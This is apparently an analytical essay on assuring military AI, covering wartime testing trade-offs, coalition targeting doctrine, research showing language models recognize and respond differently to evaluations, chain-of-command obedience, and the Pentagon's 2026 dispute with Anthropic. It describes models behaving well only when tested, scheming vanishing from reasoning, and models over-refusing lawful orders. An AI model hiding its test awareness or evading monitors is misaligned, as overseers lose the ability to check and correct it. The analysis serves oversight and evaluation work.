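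Testing also costs time, which matters a great deal in a short war. Suppose a staff uses a new model every day of a 38-day campaign until it fails so badly that they abandon it, and the chance of such a failure is q each day. Suppose also that ten days of testing at the start would prevent the failure, leaving 28 days of use. Fielding the model untested gives an average of (1 − (1 − q)³⁸) / q days of use. Testing gives more if

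(1 − (1 − q)³⁸) / q < 28, so q > about 1.7% a day

A risk of 1.7 percent a day adds up to a 49 percent chance of failure over the campaign. In this example, stopping to test during the war gives a commander more days of use only if the model is about as likely as not to fail badly. Testing before the war takes away no days of fighting, so even a small risk justifies it. The argument that assurance wins wars is therefore strong in peacetime but much weaker during a war.

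The argument partly holds if we count strikes instead of days. At 1,000 targets a day, the software would have produced 13,000 targets in 13 days, but the campaign took 38 days to carry out that many strikes. The comparison is rough, since one target may need several strikes and some targets move before anyone can attack them. But it suggests that aircraft and munitions were scarcer than targets. If so, a staff could spend longer checking its targets without striking fewer of them, and it would waste fewer bombs. If one strike in 20 had gone to a target that the software had misidentified, that would have been 650 strikes. Even an officer with no interest in assurance would care about that waste and about the civilians some of those strikes might have killed.

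Pushing for speed has not guaranteed results either. The Pentagon set a July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. According to Kane and Chaudhry's account in August, it had missed that deadline, even though its board could waive testing rules, and had not commented on the projects' status.

### Britain, NATO and a targeting room at 2:47 a.m.

America's allies face the same problem, with the added difficulty that the model may belong to someone else. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, compares the standards they apply. Britain's JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 rules on dependable AI, calls for "appropriate human oversight". NATO's principles, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. The American directive on autonomous weapons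 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

These phrases are about the human more than the machine. A careful officer can exercise all the judgment they call for and still approve a bad target if nobody has told that officer how often the model is wrong. The phrases also don't specify who must sign off on a system or what evidence that person must see. For autonomous weapons, the American directive names the senior officials who must sign off. For AI that only makes recommendations, more detailed rules or the headquarters itself has to settle who does.

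The Australian article imagines an officer who receives a target at 2:47 a.m. from a model that a coalition partner supplied. The officer has 90 seconds to decide, and the model reports a confidence of 0.94. Published Australian doctrine, the author argues, does not yet set a standard for that decision. The article proposes procedures that units could try in the meantime:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identity and any doubts about its data, and the commander acknowledges each one.
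- Staff flag targets from a model that someone has recently updated, which triggers a closer review after the strike.
- A second person must approve strikes above a set level of risk.
- The unit keeps a record of each strike, including the model and the evidence used to verify the target.

The article also suggests that a new legal review should follow whenever a supplier updates, retrains or replaces a model. Its procedures come close to putting assurance into doctrine, because they specify what evidence a commander should ask for and when old evidence lapses. The article also fits the prediction, drawn from Adamsky's work, that the first good account of how to fight with AI that is only partly trusted might come from outside the United States. But one article is weak evidence for that prediction, and no unit is obliged to adopt its proposals.

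The confidence score is the weak point because a model can report 0.94 for every target and be right half the time. The score is informative only if testers have checked that about 94 percent of targets with that score are correct. Even then, a list of seven such targets would have about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one mistake, if the errors are independent. Units could do the missing check on these scores by keeping the proposed strike records and later establishing what they had hit.

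## Why misalignment is harder to adopt as a concern than unreliability

A headquarters could learn from strike records how often its model picks the wrong target, but it would learn much less about whether the model was pursuing an aim its users had not given it. If a drone's camera misses vehicles in fog, testers can fly it in fog, count the misses and estimate the rate that crews will see later. A misaligned model may do well whenever someone is checking, which leaves an officer who worries about misalignment with little evidence to show a skeptical general.

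### What a clean trial rules out

Unlike a camera, a language model can pick up cues that it is in a trial, such as exam-style wording or a scenario that is too tidy, and respond differently than it would in a war. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) points out that good test results then have several possible explanations. The model may behave well everywhere, or only when it detects a test.

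This weakens the earlier calculation that 2,995 clean trials show a failure rate below one in 1,000. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share m of real uses but never when it recognizes a test, and that it recognizes a share r of tests. Testers will see misbehavior at a rate of m × (1 − r), and their clean trials show only that this visible rate is below one in 1,000. For real use, they show that

m < 0.001 / (1 − r)

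If the model recognizes half of the tests, the trials rule out only misbehavior rates above one in 500 real uses. If it recognizes 99 tests in 100, the limit is one in ten. If it recognizes 999 in 1,000, the trials rule out nothing. More trials help if the share of tests the model recognizes stays the same, but a new model may be better at recognizing tests.

### Evidence that models recognize tests

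Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked inside six openly available models for a signal that separated test questions from ordinary conversations. Given one prompt of each kind, the signal ranked them correctly more than 70 percent of the time at the layer where it worked best in each model, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Test questions also read differently from ordinary chats, so part of the signal may reflect style. But the models rarely mentioned being tested. At least 93.9 percent of each model's answers contained no sign of it, and the signal barely predicted the exceptions.

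Testers who rely on what a model writes can be badly misled. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two Claude models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since superseded. When the institute asked the models after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5. A tester who counted only unprompted mentions would have thought that test recognition had fallen by about four-fifths, when it had more than tripled.

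Reading a model's internal activity might solve this, but to check such a method, researchers need to know when a model has recognized a test. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to signal when it believes it is being tested. They used 164,470 fictional documents about a family of AI models that print a section sign (§) whenever they believe this. Then they trained it to stop discussing tests in its written reasoning. When a prompt identified it as one of the fictional models, it printed the sign on 99.7 percent of questions from a standard knowledge exam and in 14.8 percent of ordinary conversations. On a set of harmful requests, the rate rose from 5 to 94.3 percent when the researchers also added a statement to the prompt that this was an evaluation.

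The researchers then tried three families of methods for detecting this recognition from the model's internal activity before the sign appeared. None consistently did better than chance, although the cues were obvious. The result comes from one specially trained model, and the sign did not work well for agents, appearing only 0.4 percent of the time in one set of agent tasks even when the prompt announced an evaluation. This gap is important because military planners will want to use AI agents.

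Recognizing a test matters mainly if it changes what a model does. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI with Apollo Research, and separately by Anthropic, in which suppressing a model's awareness of being tested increased its misbehavior. The paper's title suggests a less alarming explanation, that models partly act out what researchers seem to want. Donnelly and colleagues also cite a finding by Knecht and colleagues that adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on open models' answers. The size of the effect is still disputed, but according to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

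In 2026, developers disclosed cases of their own agents misbehaving outside planned tests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends checking models during training and during use, partly because scheming can increase during training and then disappear from a model's written reasoning.

The services have one advantage here because they hold real operational data. A headquarters that tests its model on settled cases could mix them, unannounced, into the model's daily work. If the model could not distinguish them from live cases, it could not behave well only when tested.

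### What the theories would require

Posen expects civilians to intervene when they fear losing a war. With misalignment, they have no rival to point to and, so far, no documented deaths. In its January strategy, the Pentagon treated "imperfect alignment" as a smaller risk than moving slowly. A civilian leader would probably intervene only after a public incident in which a military AI system acted against its orders and nobody could explain why, or after intelligence that an enemy had planted such behavior.

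For Rosen, a sponsor would need a theory of victory in which alignment matters. One possibility is that the side that can trust its AI with long, unsupervised tasks will act faster and need fewer people to check the AI's work. War games could not test very well whether an AI deserves that trust, since a model might recognize the game as a test. But they could test the humans. Umpires could secretly program one side's AI to work against its commander and time how long the staff took to notice. That would give officers a task at which they could visibly do well or badly.

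Cultural accounts of military innovation draw attention to how services already handle insider threats. Security officers know that a trusted clerk with a clean record may be copying secrets, so they limit access, divide duties and watch for odd behavior. These precautions suit a misaligned model better than range testing does. But misalignment could be harder to notice because services also praise junior officers who depart from the letter of an order to achieve its purpose. A model that reorders priorities for a different purpose could appear to be doing the same.

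The remaining theories offer less help. A rival service has a motive to find faults in another service's model, but a misaligned model may pass the rival's tests too. Users in the field learned that torpedoes were faulty because target ships stayed afloat, but a misaligned planning agent could produce orders that all seem sensible. Horowitz's theory points to a shortage of capacity, which money cannot fully fix here. A service can hire people to read a model's internal activity, but they don't yet have a reliable method.

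### Obedience to the chain of command

The strongest candidate for bringing misalignment into doctrine is the principle, taught to every recruit, that orders come from people with the authority to give them. The White House already used this language in its June memorandum, which says that the revised directive on autonomous weapons should ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command". An officer with no interest in alignment research will immediately understand the problem with a system that takes orders from nobody.

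The idea also leads to trials with visible results. Testers can order an agent to stop halfway through a task, send it conflicting instructions from a colonel and a general, or slip a forged order into its messages, and count how often it obeys the right person. A sergeant could then check the steerability and controllability that the memorandum calls for. A model might still detect that it is being tested, but staffs could repeat some of the trials unannounced during ordinary work.

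Obedience is not enough, however, because a perfectly obedient model would also follow unlawful orders. American service members have a duty to refuse orders that are clearly illegal. A commander who wants to commit a crime normally needs several people to go along, any of whom might refuse or report the crime. Replacing them with obedient software removes that check. The memorandum defines the chain of command as serving "a lawful objective", so it does not call for blind obedience. But it does not say how an AI system should respond to an unlawful order, or who decides whether an order is unlawful.

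In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Nguyen, a former NSA official, thinks the memorandum leaves open whether the lab, the executive branch, the courts or Congress should set the limits on lawful use, and would give the job to Congress. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, supports the memorandum's emphasis on human accountability, which he says experts from both parties have long wanted, but he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out. Accountability also works mostly after the event, so a commander can know who will take the blame without knowing what the model will do.

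Teaching models to refuse unlawful orders could also make them refuse many lawful ones. Suppose one order in 10,000 is unlawful, and a model refuses 99 percent of unlawful orders and, by mistake, 1 percent of lawful ones. Out of 10,000 orders, it would refuse about 100 lawful ones and about one unlawful one. Commanders would soon demand a model that never refused. A more practical model would send doubtful orders to a military lawyer and keep a record that the commander cannot delete. That would still delay about 100 lawful orders, and a lawyer with 90 seconds to review each order may approve them all.

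A model can be loyal to its commander and still be unsafe. If told to produce 1,000 targets, it may reach that number by lowering its standards. A model devoted to one colonel might help the colonel hide a bad strike from investigators. People can also obey an order in a way that defeats its purpose, as Strategic Air Command apparently did when it installed its missile locks and set them to zeros. Doctrine would therefore have to require the system to report honestly on what it has done, as well as obey, and to let people above and outside the unit inspect it, correct it and switch it off.

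### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 civilians intervened forcefully over how an AI model might behave in war, but they described the company that made the model as the danger.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts how the relationship broke down. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept contractual bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave it three days to agree. He threatened either to label the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February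 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and on March 3, Hegseth formally applied the label.

The Pentagon's argument starts from the fact that a company shapes how its model behaves. Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could change Claude's behavior during a war, and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Some of Claude's restrictions had already blocked tasks that government users requested. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing media reports in the court record, identifies the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president that January. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a supporter of the Pentagon's position argues that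 a vendor creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander could reasonably worry about such uncertainty during an operation.

Anthropic answered that its limits reflected what Claude could safely do, and told the Pentagon that the model could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. It also said that the limits existed only in writing. Once the Pentagon has deployed a model, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before approving it. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Some of the refused requests that the government cited came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the government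 to resolve them.

Hegseth used two laws, and two courts reached opposite results:

| | District court, Northern California | Appeals court, District of Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026, by two votes to one |
| Law | Section 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
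| Outcome | Set the label aside | Upheld the label |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The difference between the laws explains much of the disagreement. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority held that the 2018 law covers a company that manipulates a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority considered the company's good intentions irrelevant and had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law was aimed at deceptive sabotage and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its terms.

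On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published on November 20, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November.

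Both sides have a point about control. Anthropic could not switch Claude off inside a classified network. But the Pentagon will want new versions, and Anthropic decides how to train them. The appeals court said the military could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

The California court noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of Anthropic as the only special reason for the supply-risk label. At the appeals hearing, the judges conflated that distrust with concern about unpredictable models. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas saying "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao calling it "a fundamental black box". Unpredictability is a reason to test a model from any vendor, since a new vendor's model may be unpredictable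 too.

The California court also observed that the Pentagon never explained in the record why its own testing could not catch hidden biases or "drift". Research on models that recognize when they are being tested now suggests a possible reason, which applies equally to models from the companies the Pentagon turned to instead.

### Whether fear of the vendor crowds out fear of the model

The June memorandum made the Pentagon's side of the dispute policy by barring companies from disabling or altering military AI systems without approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* points out that a company therefore could not withdraw a deployed model on its own, even over safety concerns. The rule has a sound military basis, since nobody wants a supplier to shut down a weapon during a battle. But it does not cover a model that pursues the wrong aim without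 outside interference.

A military service can more easily adopt a concern about the vendor than one about the model itself. The first concern involves a human opponent with a motive, which suits Posen's account of why civilians intervene and fits what security officers already do. Part of the remedy is also easy, because a technician can compare digital fingerprints and confirm in minutes that the model on a network is the one testers approved. But an office that runs this check every day could believe it was doing AI assurance while learning nothing about how the model behaves.

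The dispute may also discourage companies from sharing bad news. Anthropic told a customer that its product was not reliable enough for a particular job, and the government responded in part by treating the company as a threat. The dispute also involved public criticism and a refusal to give up contract terms, but another company's lawyers might still advise it to keep quiet about a model's odd behavior. That would be a serious loss, because only the developer can watch a model during training, when some of the best evidence of misalignment may appear.

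The Pentagon has made its testing problem bigger by adding AI vendors to reduce its dependence on one company. Kane and Chaudhry report that it went from one vendor to eight on its most highly classified networks without expanding its evaluation capacity to match. If each vendor replaced one model every three months, testers would face 32 new models a year. At 2,995 trials per model, they would have to run almost 96,000 trials a year. Having eight vendors does make it easier to stop using a bad model, and testers can compare the models' answers to find suspicious differences.

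A model with a secret backdoor from its vendor and a model with a hidden aim of its own present much the same problem, since both behave well in trials and badly later. To look for either, a service needs the model's internal files, unannounced tests, records from real use and people who can interpret them. Congress and the Pentagon may be more willing to pay for these to guard against a disloyal vendor than against a misaligned model, but specialists hired to find backdoors could probably look for hidden aims too.

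The proposal in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* might serve both purposes. It calls for the military to own the software that coordinates its drones and targets, partly so that a chief executive's decision cannot affect it. It also calls for evaluation after missions to find out where the software fails. Ownership would settle who can change the software, but the government could still own a model it does not understand.

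The standard testing methods that the memorandum ordered will be a good indication of whether concern about vendors has crowded out concern about the model's own behavior. If the methods only establish that nobody has tampered with a model, then it has. If they require tests that the model is unlikely to recognize as tests, and compare its behavior in them with its behavior in real use, the dispute will have produced something useful for both concerns. If the methods stay classified, outsiders may have to judge from the kinds of specialists the Pentagon hires.
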